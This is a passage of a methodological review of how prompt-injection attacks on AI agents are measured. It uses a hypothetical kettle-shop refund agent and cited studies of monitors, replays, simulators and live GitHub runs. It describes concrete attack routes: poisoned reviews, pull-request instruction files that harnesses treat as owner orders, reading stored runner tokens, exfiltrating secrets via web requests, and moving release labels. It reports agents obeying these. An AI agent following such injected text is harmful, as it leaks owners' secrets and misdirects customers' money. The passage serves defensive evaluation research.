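Leong encountered the same limit. In 31 of 42 trials where an agent with a valid token acted as a deputy, the agent caused deletions within the token's scope. The token permitted these deletions, so the monitor worked as designed, but it could not check whether anyone wanted them. In the kettle shop, a £40 refund to the right card satisfies every rule even if the kettle arrived in perfect condition.

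More information can help in such cases, though more argument checking won't. Chen and colleagues suggest sending legitimate updates through a separate trusted program, so that they no longer look the same as the attacker's. Aljumaily and colleagues used a formula to simulate a reviewer who had to approve even low-severity actions once the agent had read untrusted content. With the strictest monitor in place, this review cut the average harm from a compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26, assuming real reviewers are as attentive as the simulated one.

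For agents that plan machine maintenance, *ConfGuard* (2026) instead uses a monitor that compares proposed values with a calibrated physical model of the equipment. The monitor rejects values that are inconsistent with the model, even if they come from a permitted source. Such a monitor might catch some false pressure readings, but it would miss those within the plausible range. The shop has no comparable model for checking whether a kettle arrived broken, so it would have to ask for evidence that the agent can't supply, such as the returned kettle.

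## Failures that occur without an attack

Suppose the kettle shop removes every injected instruction from its test and runs the same tasks again. In some clean runs, the agent still refunds the wrong card because it misreads an order record. In others, it never opens the seller's review that used to carry the attack, or it writes a tool call that the harness can't interpret. These failures also happen in attacked runs, where they change the attack success rate.

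This baseline instability takes four forms, and they bias the measured rate in different directions:

| Form | In the kettle shop | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | The same review hijacks the agent in one run but not in the next | Up or down by chance |
| Spontaneous violation | The agent refunds a wrong card that no attacker named | Up, if the oracle counts any wrong refund |
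| Failure before exposure | The order lookup fails, so the agent never reads the poisoned review | Down |
| Unparseable output | The agent writes a refund call in a format the harness doesn't accept | Usually down, because the oracle finds no attack |

These biases can partly cancel, so a plausible attack success rate is no evidence that they are absent.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely candidate, so testers often expect every run to produce identical results.

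An agent can behave differently when the same task is repeated, even at temperature zero. Computers round the sums behind the probabilities, and the order of the additions can depend on how a server divides its work, so two nearly tied candidates for the next token may swap places. One different token can change a tool call, which gives the agent a different result to read and may lead it to take different steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs, testing twelve combinations of model, temperature and harness ten times each. The share of tasks solved varied between repeats even at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature to zero never reduced this variation, and for the model Qwen3-32B in one harness the reported figure rose from 0.7% to 1.2%.

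An agent is unlikely to repeat a long task exactly. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that probe software for weaknesses, mentions two customers who rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It explains that if the model makes L choices in a run, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same twice, then the probability that two runs are identical is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99, that limit is 82% for 20 choices and 37% for 100. Lowering the temperature helps a little, but the paper predicts a larger benefit from having ordinary code make the choices wherever it can.

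Runs that differ in detail may still end the same way. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order and varied only the arguments, and this variation had no significant link to whether they completed the task. This is less reassuring for a security test, since the arguments in the kettle shop, for example, hold the card number and the amount.

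The effect on a total score is often small. *MemCode* (2026) reports that when a memory test of 1,540 questions was run six times at temperature zero, the scores spanned 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. But small swings can still mislead someone comparing two designs. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which several agents work out which rare disease a patient might have. Removing agents that act only after the system has ranked the diseases should not have changed the ranking's accuracy, but it moved by up to 2.4 points across 624 patients because each test ran the ranking agent again. Taken at face value, the largest change would have meant that the agent that writes the explanation was making the diagnosis worse. The kettle shop could make the same mistake by running two versions of a warning prompt once each and keeping the one with the better score.

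An agent's total score can also stay nearly constant across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a small web agent to resist injections and tested it on 150 form-filling tasks, three times each. One model simulated the web pages and another judged the results. Before training and without an attack, the agent completed 114, 110 and 113 tasks in the three runs. It completed 95 tasks in all three runs, 22 in none, and the other 33 in one or two. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs and the share solved in all three. For this agent, those shares are 85% and 63%, and the average across runs is 75%.

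For an attack, success in at least one run is often the more relevant measure, because a patient attacker can try again. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tested coding agents against fraudulent websites that first give useful help. They allowed up to two attempts in each of 56 environments and counted a success if either attempt worked. If runs are independent, an attack that works in half of single runs would score 75% under that rule. Runs without an attack should also get two attempts, because a mistake that occurs in 20% of single runs would occur at least once in 36% of pairs.

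Some of the variation comes from the oracle. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), researchers ran two agents from start to finish three times, and the standard deviations of their success rates were 1.21 and 0.70 points. They also had a language model judge one set of recorded runs three times. Those runs used the same two underlying models in a different configuration. Although the agents' behaviour was now fixed, the standard deviations were still 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the judge clearly added noise. The kettle shop can avoid this noise by using code to compare the refunded card with the card on the order.

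### Separating the attack from the agent's own mistakes

Averaging over many runs reduces random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the agent makes regularly. Suppose the shop's oracle counts every refund to a wrong card and records 20 in 100 clean runs and 50 in 100 attacked runs. Reporting a 50% attack success rate would attribute some of the agent's own mistakes to the attacker.

Let p₀ be the rate of the counted event in clean runs and p₁ the rate in attacked runs. The excess, p₁ − p₀, is 30 percentage points here, and it measures how many more runs went wrong because of the attack. The attack could only make a visible difference in the 80 runs that would otherwise have gone right, however. If it works with probability q, independently of the agent's own mistakes, then

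p₁ = p₀ + (1 − p₀)q, and therefore q = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

In the example, q is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%.

Without the independence assumption or further evidence, the shop knows only that q lies between 30% and 50%. The totals would be the same whether the attack worked only in runs that would otherwise have gone right, which would make q 30%, or also in all 20 runs that were going wrong anyway, which would make q 50%.

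Some overlap is likely, because a long and muddled order record could make the agent both more error-prone and easier to mislead. The shop can check this by separating tasks with muddled records from those with tidy ones. Suppose each group makes up half the tasks. With muddled records, the agent refunds a wrong card in 20 of 50 clean runs and 35 of 50 attacked runs. With tidy records, it does so in 0 of 50 clean runs and 15 of 50 attacked runs. The formula gives 50% for the muddled records and 30% for the tidy ones. The average is 40%, so the pooled 37.5% was slightly too low.

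An attack can also prevent mistakes the agent would otherwise have made. After paying the attacker, an agent may treat the refund as finished and never reach the step where it would have entered the wrong card. Subtracting 20 points for such mistakes then removes too much and understates the attack's effect.

### A monitor that stops errors as well as attacks

The tests of four monitors by Aljumaily and colleagues included 78 clean runs for each combination of model and defence. Without a defence, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, committed spontaneous violations in 40% of them. The larger Qwen2.5-7B committed none. The results for the smaller model show how differently a defence can affect errors and attacks:

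| Defence, with Qwen2.5-1.5B | Clean runs with a forbidden action | Attacked runs that met the attacker's goal | Clean runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 66% | 50% |
| Warning in the prompt | 35% | 65% | 59% |
| List of permitted tools | 4% | 42% | 78% |
| Task-bound permissions | 0% | 1.3% | 71% |

The list of permitted tools prevented nine-tenths of the model's own violations but only about a third of the attacks. Presumably the model's mistakes often involved tools the task didn't need, while many attacks misused tools it did need. A tester who counted all forbidden actions together would overrate the list as a protection against attackers.

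Suppose Aljumaily and colleagues had counted any forbidden action, not just the attacker's call, and that errors and attacks were independent. The undefended small model would then have scored 1 − (0.34 × 0.60), or about 80%, and the strictest monitor would have cut this to about 1%. With the larger model, the same monitor cut the rate from 86% to 8%. Both drops are about 78 points, but about 14 of the small model's points would come from runs in which the only forbidden action was the model's own error.

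Preventing those errors is useful, since a customer loses as much from a misdirected refund as from a stolen one. But it isn't evidence of resistance to attackers, and the benefit disappears with a model that doesn't make the errors. The monitor's effect on task completion also depends on the model. With the small model, the strictest monitor raised completion from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised calls that would have spoiled the task. The 95% interval for this gain is 5 to 35 points. The larger model completed 99% of its tasks with or without the monitor. If the kettle shop tests with a small model and then deploys a better one, it shouldn't promise its staff that the monitor will make the agent more reliable.

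### Incompetence that looks like security

An injection in a seller's review can succeed only if the agent reads the review and then obeys it:

attack success rate = P(reaches the injection) × P(obeys, having reached it).

Suppose one agent often fails at the order lookup, so it reaches the review in only 50% of runs, but it obeys the injection in 80% of those. Its attack success rate is 40%. A more reliable agent reaches the review in 95% of runs and obeys the injection in 60% of those, so its attack success rate is 57%. The first agent looks safer even though it is more likely to obey the injection when it reaches the review.

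As long as nothing changes, attackers will hijack the first agent less often, but only because it has a fault that the shop will want to repair. If a better lookup tool lets that agent reach the review in 95% of runs, its attack success rate will rise to 76%, even though it treats injected instructions the same way as before.

Differences in exposure can also hide differences between attackers. In the experiments by Hashmi and colleagues, the attacker is a model that monitors the web agent and decides whether and when to request an injection. Averaged over seven versions of the agent, task completion was nearly the same against version 2 of the attacker (52.8%) as against version 3 (52.4%). But version 2 requested an injection in only 66.5% of runs, compared with 78.6% for version 3. In the runs with a request, the agents completed 41.0% of tasks against version 2 and 46.2% against version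 3.

The same adjustment widens the gap between clean and attacked completion for the fully trained agent from 23.85 to 31.88 points. Neither number is clearly right, because the attackers chose when to act, so the runs with an injection may have been harder or easier than the rest. The agent also may not see a requested attack, because the model that simulates the web pages can soften or drop it. With Kimi-K3, a large model from outside the training process, as the attacker, the requested injection appeared on the page in 72% to 81% of runs.

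An agent that obeys an injection may still lack the skill to do what the attacker wants. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B and asked it to summarise web pages with hidden instructions to send a secret from its prompt to the attacker's server. When the instructions were in the main text of a directly opened page, all 30 runs sent data if one request was enough, but only 23 of 30 did if the agent had to split the secret across several requests. For instructions in the page's description field, the number fell from 29 to 18. The researchers suggest that splitting the secret is harder because longer instructions compete with more text for the model's attention and because the model has to keep track of the pieces. They didn't test a more capable model, which might manage the longer procedure and so be easier to exploit.

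AgentDojo checks whether the agent can do the attacker's task at all, but this check would not identify an agent that could make the payment but never opens the poisoned review. To identify such an agent, the harness has to record whether the injected text entered the model's prompt in each run. The shop can then report how often the agent sees the injected text and, when it does, how often it obeys. Multiplying these two rates gives the attack success rate, so the shop can predict how a better lookup tool would change it. The prediction assumes that the agent would obey equally often in the runs it now fails to finish, which the shop can test only after fixing the tool.

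### Output the oracle cannot parse

Suppose the oracle finds a wrong refund in 40 of 100 attacked runs, finds none in another 40, and can't interpret the output of the remaining 20. Counting those 20 as failed attacks gives an attack success rate of 40%. Dropping them gives 50% (40 of 80), and counting them as successful attacks gives 60%. Readers can work out this range only if the tester publishes the number of runs the oracle couldn't interpret.

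Aljumaily and colleagues report that undecodable or empty outputs ended 13% of attacked runs with the smaller model and 1% with the larger, even though their software accepted several irregular formats. They warn that these outputs may hide attacks, which makes the measured attack rates lower bounds. If the undefended runs had the same share of such outputs, the smaller model's attack rate could be as high as 79% instead of the measured 66%, while the larger model's could be at most 87% instead of 86%. The apparent difference between the models therefore depends partly on how well each writes tool calls.

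The problem was worse when the researchers measured how often the smaller model obeyed six kinds of injection. It almost never obeyed the two supposedly strongest kinds, but that result may be misleading because only 58% and 50% of the outputs in those conditions were tool calls. The rest contained neither a tool call nor any language of refusal. The researchers did not investigate the cause, and they advise against reading the low rates as robustness. A production harness that prompts the model to correct a malformed reply might get an executable attack on the second try.

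Even a small number of lost runs can matter when successful attacks are rare. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six models and dropped the runs that timed out or produced unparseable output, which were fewer than 2% of the total. For one common form of injection, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs. Two per cent is more than a fifth of the lowest rate, though it is minor beside the highest.

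Testers can also miss attempts that the agent made. In one experiment, Lan and colleagues added a filter that blocks web requests with random-looking parameters, such as secret keys. The recorded share of runs with an attempted leak fell from 100% to 0%. Yet the filter acts only on requests the model has already written, so it should not have prevented the first attempt. The researchers suggest that the model avoids such parameters when the filter is active. Unless the agent could tell that the filter was there, a change in what the harness recorded as an attempt seems more likely.

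### Counting only the attacker's action

The simplest way to exclude spontaneous violations is to count only the action that the attacker requested. In the kettle shop, the injected review would name one card, and the oracle would count only refunds to that card. The agent is very unlikely to pick the attacker's card by accident.

Lan and colleagues measured p₀ directly. Their oracle is a server that records every request sent to the attacker's address. The agent never contacted it in 120 control runs with harmless pages, but did so in 423 of 480 attacked runs (88.1%). With 0 contacts in 120 runs, the true p₀ could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence, but even then the formula would lower the 88.1% only to 87.8%.

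That zero was almost guaranteed, however, because the harmless pages contained no injected instructions and the agent had no reason to know the attacker's address. The control rules out stray traffic and recording errors, but it can't show whether the agent would send secrets somewhere else without being attacked. The benign control used by Xu and colleagues has the same limitation. None of their three agents produced a hit, but a hit required a particular change on the server with the right parameters, and every task could be completed without the harmful action.

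A broader oracle can detect failures in clean runs. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help to run computer networks, and it counts any unsafe choice of tool, such as a configuration change without verified approval. It has 80 attack scenarios and 40 benign ones, and the benign scenarios can also include the dangerous tools. An agent could therefore make an unsafe change in a clean run, so a low rate of unsafe choices in those runs would be informative. To isolate the effect of the attack, though, each attack scenario would need a benign counterpart that differed only in the injected text. Otherwise, some of the difference in rates between attack and clean runs could come from the tasks.

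Narrow counting also misses harm. Two people labelled 200 attacked runs from the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, and each agreed with the automatic rule on at least 96% of them. The disagreements included runs that the rule scored as no attack, although the model had pursued the attacker's goal through an unexpected tool or expressed it in different words. In the kettle shop, an injection might confuse the agent into refunding a third person's card instead of the attacker's or the correct one. The attack caused that refund, but the narrow oracle would not count it. Counting every wrong refund and subtracting the clean rate would include it, so the shop has reason to report both measures.

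### Comparing clean and attacked runs in pairs

Some tasks are harder than others, and a comparison between different sets of tasks can mistake this for an effect of the attack. Testers can avoid that by running the same task with the same settings twice, once clean and once attacked. From the saved runs of their web agents, Hashmi and colleagues assembled 9,449 such pairs:

| | Attacked run succeeded | Attacked run failed |
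|---|---|---|
| **Clean run succeeded** | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| **Clean run failed** | 5.5% | 16.6% |

In 29.1% of pairs, the agent succeeded without the attack and failed with it, while in 5.5% the reverse happened. Because the injections were designed to make the agent fail, the reversals mostly reflect run-to-run variation, which must also account for some of the 29.1%. The net effect of the attack is 29.1 − 5.5, or 23.6 percentage points. Runs without the attack failed 22.1% of the time. If the attack's effect is independent of these ordinary failures, the probability that it spoils a run that would otherwise succeed is 23.6 / 77.9, or about 30%.

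The 5.5% understates how often chance changes a result, because the attack also spoils some of the runs that would have succeeded by luck. If the attack spoils 30% of otherwise successful runs regardless of the task, then in about 7.9% of pairs of clean runs of the same task, the first should fail and the second succeed, with the reverse equally common. We can check this against the three clean runs of each task. Before training, 33 of the 150 tasks had mixed results, which gives a rate of about 7.3%. For the fully trained agent, 27 tasks had mixed results, which gives 6.0%. These rates are close enough to 7.9% that treating the attack's effect as independent of the task is a reasonable approximation here, although they cover only two of the seven versions of the agent.

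The 23.6 points measure lost task completion, not how often an attacker could make the agent do something specific, and the researchers didn't check that every task remained possible after the injection. In 13.4% of the changes from success to failure, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs, and the judge changed its verdict because the agent's final message was different. For the kettle shop, that would be like recording a correct refund as a failure because the agent told the customer the system had blocked it.

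Each clean run also appears in up to three pairs, one for each version of the attacker, so the 9,449 pairs provide less evidence than 9,449 independent pairs would. Pairing doesn't remove the randomness within a run either, so a single pair in which the clean run succeeds and the attacked run fails may be a coincidence. The shop needs to repeat both runs.

### Replaying a clean run with the injection inserted

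Two runs of the same task may diverge before the agent reaches the injection. The tester can prevent this by saving a clean run, replaying it up to the point where the agent would read the poisoned content, inserting the injection there and letting the agent continue. Every replay then reaches the injection, so the tester won't mistake a failed lookup for resistance to the attack.

Hashmi and colleagues trained their attacker on replays. They saved several clean runs of each task and inserted the attacker's proposed injection into each. They rewarded the attacker only if the original run had succeeded and the replay failed, which excluded tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Each replay kept the original run's earlier steps and random seed, but not the random state of the servers that ran the models, so the attacker could still be rewarded for some failures that happened by chance.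 A tester can measure how often this happens by also continuing the saved run several times without the injection, then subtract that failure rate from the rate with the injection.

Kale and Vishwanath checked how closely a replay matches an ordinary attacked run. For four models and a quarter of their AgentDojo tasks, they repeated the tool calls from each clean run with the injected text in place. In 85% to 89% of cases, the resulting prompt matched the one from the separate attacked run token for token. They explain that the injection usually arrives before the two runs diverge. In a longer task, where the agent makes many choices before it reads the injection, fewer prompts would match.

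Their main experiments show why the clean comparison has to come from the same point in the task. They studied probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and flag tool results that may contain an injection. Researchers usually train these probes only on attacked runs, using the moments when the agent has just read an injection as positive examples and the other moments as negative ones. The probes looked almost perfect by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But a calculation from seven simple facts, such as the step number and text length, scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's internal activity.

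Kale and Vishwanath tested the usual probes on clean runs, at the same moments when injections arrive in attacked runs. The probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments in applications they had seen in training. They had largely learned when injections tend to arrive, a fault that did not show in the attacked runs. Adding clean examples to the training data helped most when the examples came from those same moments. With one type of detector, these matched examples cut false alarms from 57% to 22%, while the same number of clean examples from other moments cut them only to 45%.

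Replays measure only how the agent responds once it has reached the injection, so the tester still needs ordinary runs to find out how often it gets that far. If the tester replays only successful clean runs, the result also excludes tasks that the agent can't yet do. A better model may do those tasks and encounter the attacks hidden in them. A faithful replay must restore the conversation, the tools' records, and any notes that earlier runs left in the memory store. This is straightforward with invented records and mock tools, but the shop can't undo a real refund to replay the same moment.

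## Mock tools and the real platform

The shop can replay a mock refund as often as it likes because it has no consequences. The mock tool may be only a few lines of code that look up an order, reduce a balance and return the words "refund issued". The real tool contacts a payment service over the network and logs in with a key stored on the shop's server. The payment service checks what that key permits before the money leaves the account. Any of these steps may be exploitable or may stop an attacker.

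Leaving them out can cause two kinds of error. A false alarm is an attack that succeeds in the test but would fail in production. A missed attack fails in the test but would succeed in production. Each omission can cause either:

| Left out of the mock | How this can raise a false alarm | How this can hide an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials left on disk | The tester plants a key in a file that production doesn't have | Production keeps a payment key in a file the agent can read, but the test machine has no such file |
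| Permission scopes | The mock refunds any amount, but the real key has a limit of £100 | The real key can also change the shop's bank details, which the mock doesn't offer |
| Network restrictions | The mock reports that data reached the attacker, but production blocks unknown addresses | The mock rejects unknown addresses, but production allows them |
| Event-dispatch rules, which decide what starts the agent | The tester starts the agent by hand on a message that would never start it in production | In production every new review starts the agent, but no test begins that way |
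| Order in which configuration loads | Injected text replaces the shop's instructions in the test, but production loads the genuine ones afterwards | Production loads a file that an attacker can edit as part of the shop's instructions, but the mock presents it as ordinary data |
| Irreversible effects | The mock counts a refund as paid at once, but the real service holds it for a day and staff can cancel it | The mock resets after every run, so many small thefts never add up |

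Whether a test overstates or understates an agent's vulnerability often depends on how the mock responds to requests its author didn't plan for. A mock that always reports success tends to raise false alarms, and one that returns an empty result tends to hide attacks.

### Three simulators compared with a live platform

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for agents that review code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An outsider proposes changes to a project by submitting a pull request, which contains the changes and a description. Many projects now have an agent review pull requests automatically. GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, which copies the proposed files and runs the agent with a token that gives access to the project. Workflow files specify when and how GitHub runs such jobs, and a September 2026 search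 of GitHub for Anthropic's agent alone found about 30,300 that referred to it.

The researchers built a framework that attacks these agents on the real platform. For each run, it creates a new project, installs the agent's workflow file, plants the attack in a pull request or a bug report, and waits for GitHub to start the agent. It then checks GitHub for changes, such as a token appearing in a public comment, and deletes the project. The researchers attacked only their own projects and paid for every run.

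To find out what results simulators would have given, the researchers wrote ten injection tasks and adapted them to three existing simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools. Six of the tasks depend on something that exists only on a real runner, such as a token left on disk. Two attempt something that the real platform blocks. The last two are controls, on which the simulators and the platform should give the same result. Running the ten tasks with five models and two user tasks gave 100 combinations. Of these, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a corresponding live result, and the researchers call these 69 attack channels. On the live platform, 14 of them succeeded and 55 failed.

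| | Live successes detected, of 14 | Live successes missed, of 14 | False alarms, of 55 | Agreement with live execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| A rule that always answers "safe" | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators that agreed most with the live results detected nothing. Four out of five attacks failed live, so a simulator that never raises an alarm is right that often. It also raises no false alarms, but this doesn't show that it can tell successful attacks from failed ones.

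AgentDojo's verdicts only weakly predicted which attacks would succeed on the real platform. Attacks succeeded there through 4 of the 12 channels it flagged (33%) and 10 of the 57 it passed as safe (18%), compared with 20% of all channels. A project owner who relied on a "safe" verdict would have been only slightly better off than one who had run no test.

Attacks could go undetected even when the model obeyed the injection. When GitHub's standard software copies a project onto the runner, it writes the project's access token, lightly encoded, into a settings file. One attack asks the agent to look up that setting and include it in the review. On the real runner, an agent that complies finds a working token and posts it in public. In the simulator, the agent can run the same command, but the file doesn't exist, so the imitation shell returns nothing and the oracle records a failed attack.

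The false alarms have the opposite cause. The simulators did not enforce two restrictions that the real runner does, so an attack appeared to succeed when the model obeyed it. One task asks the agent to print the token from an environment variable, a named value that a program can pass to other programs it starts, but the real runner's sandbox removes the variable before the agent's commands run. Another asks the agent to send data to an outside server, which the runner's network rules forbid.

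Counting the agent's attempts to read the token, even if nothing came back, would have caught some of the missed attacks, but it would also have counted attempts that the real platform stops. A better approach is to measure in the simulator how often the model attempts the command, and to check on the real platform what the command returns. The second check needs no language model, because a script can run the same command on a runner.

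### An attack that worked only from the owner's account

Isbarov and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to suggest attacks. One suggestion targeted a workflow in which an agent repairs code after the project's automatic tests fail. The attacker submits a pull request containing a test designed to fail, with instructions hidden in its error message. The workflow passes the error log to the agent, which follows the instructions and moves the project's release label to an unreviewed version. Anyone who downloads the release by that label would get the attacker's code.

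The researchers tried this from the project owner's account, and it worked in all five runs. When they submitted the same pull request from an outside account, the agent never started. The workflow runs only if GitHub's record of the event lists a pull request, and GitHub leaves that list empty when the request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Rewording the attack could not have got round this. The researchers dropped the attack from their results because it requires existing permission to change the project.

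A simulation that starts by giving the agent the log would have falsely indicated a serious vulnerability. The live test did the same at first, because the testers used the wrong account. Testing on the real platform helps only if the tester has the same access as the attacker. In the kettle shop, a staff member could make this mistake by testing the agent while logged in as an administrator.

The comparison with simulators uses the same kind of attack as one of its two controls, classing it as an attack that a simulator can represent faithfully. That is true only for the owner's account, not an outsider's, and the description of the control doesn't specify which account is used.

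Dispatch rules can also give outsiders access. Another workflow starts an agent called Cline whenever anyone mentions it in a comment on a bug report. The researchers wrote a bug report that asked the agent to list the owner's private projects. Running on GPT-4o-mini, the agent published the list in all five runs. The attack needed both a rule that let strangers start the agent and a login with permissions beyond that project. A mock tool that returned a prepared list of public projects would have hidden the problem.

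### How much the comparison shows

AgentDojo missed 71% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 14.5% of the failed ones as successful. These rates don't apply to simulators in general, because Isbarov and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to reveal both kinds of error. They picked six of the ten because the attacks depend on the state of a real runner, and two because the platform blocks the attacks. AgentDojo would probably have made fewer mistakes if most of the tasks had involved only reading and forwarding messages, which it simulates well. The study still shows why both kinds of error occur.

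The rates are also less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. The 95% interval for AgentDojo's share of missed attacks, 45% to 88%, treats the channels as independent, but all 69 channels come from the same ten tasks. If a task depends on a file that the simulator lacks, it will fail there with every model. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Each channel ran five times in each simulator and had the same result every time, as expected when a file is missing from every run.

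The researchers point out that nobody designed the three simulators to imitate GitHub's runners, and they say that a simulator with the runner's state added "would narrow this gap". They don't conclude that simulation is a bad method. Their suggestion is plausible, since a tester who knows where the token is can put a dummy token in the same place. But the tester has to know what to add. The researchers found the stored token only after the sandbox and the network rules had blocked three simpler attacks, and they say it was discoverable only through real execution. That may be too strong, because a one-line setting stops GitHub's software from storing the token, and somebody who read the settings could have worked out that it was there.

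A file missing from a simulator can also make a useful defence look ineffective. On the live platform, that setting reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six, and the agent still completed all five benign review tasks. In a simulator with no token file, the setting would have made no difference, and a tester might have dismissed it.

Isbarov and colleagues use simulation themselves to develop attacks. Their software can rebuild the prompt the agent would receive and send it straight to the model, which takes less than five seconds per attempt, compared with one or two minutes for a live run. They then determine whether a promising attack works by testing it on GitHub. Simulating first speeds up the search, but they may still discard attacks that would succeed only on the real platform.

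### Instruction files that the harness trusts

The most serious attacks in the study exploited the way the harness loads its configuration. Coding agents look for a file of project instructions before they start work, and they treat its contents as coming from the owner. The runner copies the proposed version of the project, including any files an outsider has added. An outsider can therefore give orders to the reviewing agent by adding an instruction file to the pull request.

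Isbarov and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on each of nine models. Seven obeyed both, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Models were much better at resisting instructions in a pull request description or the text of a bug report. Excluding an attack that only runs up the owner's bill, six of the nine refused every instruction they received that way. In the clearest comparison, the researchers gave three Gemini models the same instruction to steal a secret key. With each model, it failed in all five runs when placed in the pull request description and succeeded in all five when placed in the instruction file.

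The model's response depends on where the harness puts the text. A simulator that returns the instruction file as the result of a file-reading tool tests how the model treats untrusted data. On the real platform, the model would receive the same text as instructions from the owner, so the test could easily miss the attack.

One of the instruction-file attacks didn't need any tools. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed that type of code. Claude then approved the flawed part, though it had reported the flaw in a run without the file. The harm came from the agent's failure to give a warning, so checks on its tool calls would have had nothing to block.

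Results can differ from one live platform to another. The researchers adapted two attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from GitHub to workflows they had written for GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. The attack through instruction files worked in all five runs on all three platforms. The other attack, which tried to steal a token through the description, failed every time on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded every time on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face workflow gave the description the same authority as the owner's instructions, but they didn't confirm this.

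A live result also depends on the settings. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from runs that outsiders trigger, so the Gemini key would not have been available to steal. The researchers switched to a trigger that supplies them, which Google documents with a security warning. The theft is therefore a real danger for projects that use that trigger, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work with the default.

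### The same attacks in another harness

A test may use real commands and real files but still replace the production harness with a simpler one. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by taking attacks that had succeeded in one harness and repeating them in two others.

Their main benchmark has 40 tasks for command-line agents, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks hidden in files, program output and other material the agent reads. They ran 19 models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness whose only tool runs one shell command per turn. Coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI instead offer separate tools with defined parameters. The researchers selected 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in one of these products. The attack succeeded again in 102 of them, or 22.4%.

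| New harness and model | Attack success rate in Mini-SWE-Agent | Successful cases replayed | Succeeded again | User's task completed in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
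| Codex CLI, GPT-5 Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

In the new harnesses, 78% of the replayed attacks failed, but some of them would probably have failed in a replay in the old harness too. The researchers don't report such a replay, so the share of failures caused by the new harnesses is unknown. GPT-5.4, for example, had an attack success rate of 15%. If every attack on it had the same 15% chance of working in any run, the 50 selected cases would be those that succeeded by chance, and replaying them in the same harness would again give about 15%. The result in Codex CLI was 16%, so on this assumption the change of harness made no difference.

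At the other extreme, each attack might either always work or never work. Replaying a successful attack in the old harness would then work every time, and the whole drop to 16% would be due to the new harness. The truth probably lies between these extremes, because runs can differ even at temperature zero, which the researchers used. With Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks that had already succeeded worked again in 28% of cases, about three times the model's overall rate. This suggests that some attacks exploit a weakness that persists when the harness changes, although the estimate is based on only 25 cases.

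GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, and its errors would also make the attacks look weaker in the replay. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 219 of the runs. Of the attacks in that sample that GPT-4o-mini had called successful, about 30% were not successful according to the human consensus. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rate is probably lower overall. Still, any failed attack that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly counted as a success could enter the replay, where it would most likely fail again.

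Another possible reason is that some of the models struggled with the new tools. GPT-4o-mini completed only 13.6% of the users' tasks in Codex CLI, compared with 54% in a similar set of attacked runs in Mini-SWE-Agent. As with the kettle shop's failed order lookups, attacks may have succeeded less often because the models couldn't use the tools well, rather than because they resisted the attacks.

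The researchers replayed only attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, so they could not discover any that fail there and work elsewhere. GitHub instruction files could produce such a case, because they work only if the harness loads them. The experiment shows that some attacks carry over to other harnesses, but not whether Claude Code or Codex CLI is safer overall. Nguyen and colleagues say that it doesn't give attack success rates for those products, and they warn that the ranking of models may change with the harness.

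A spending limit can affect the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the main benchmark, at 3.2%, but a limit on the cost of each run cut many of its runs short. The researchers advise against treating this figure as evidence of robustness.

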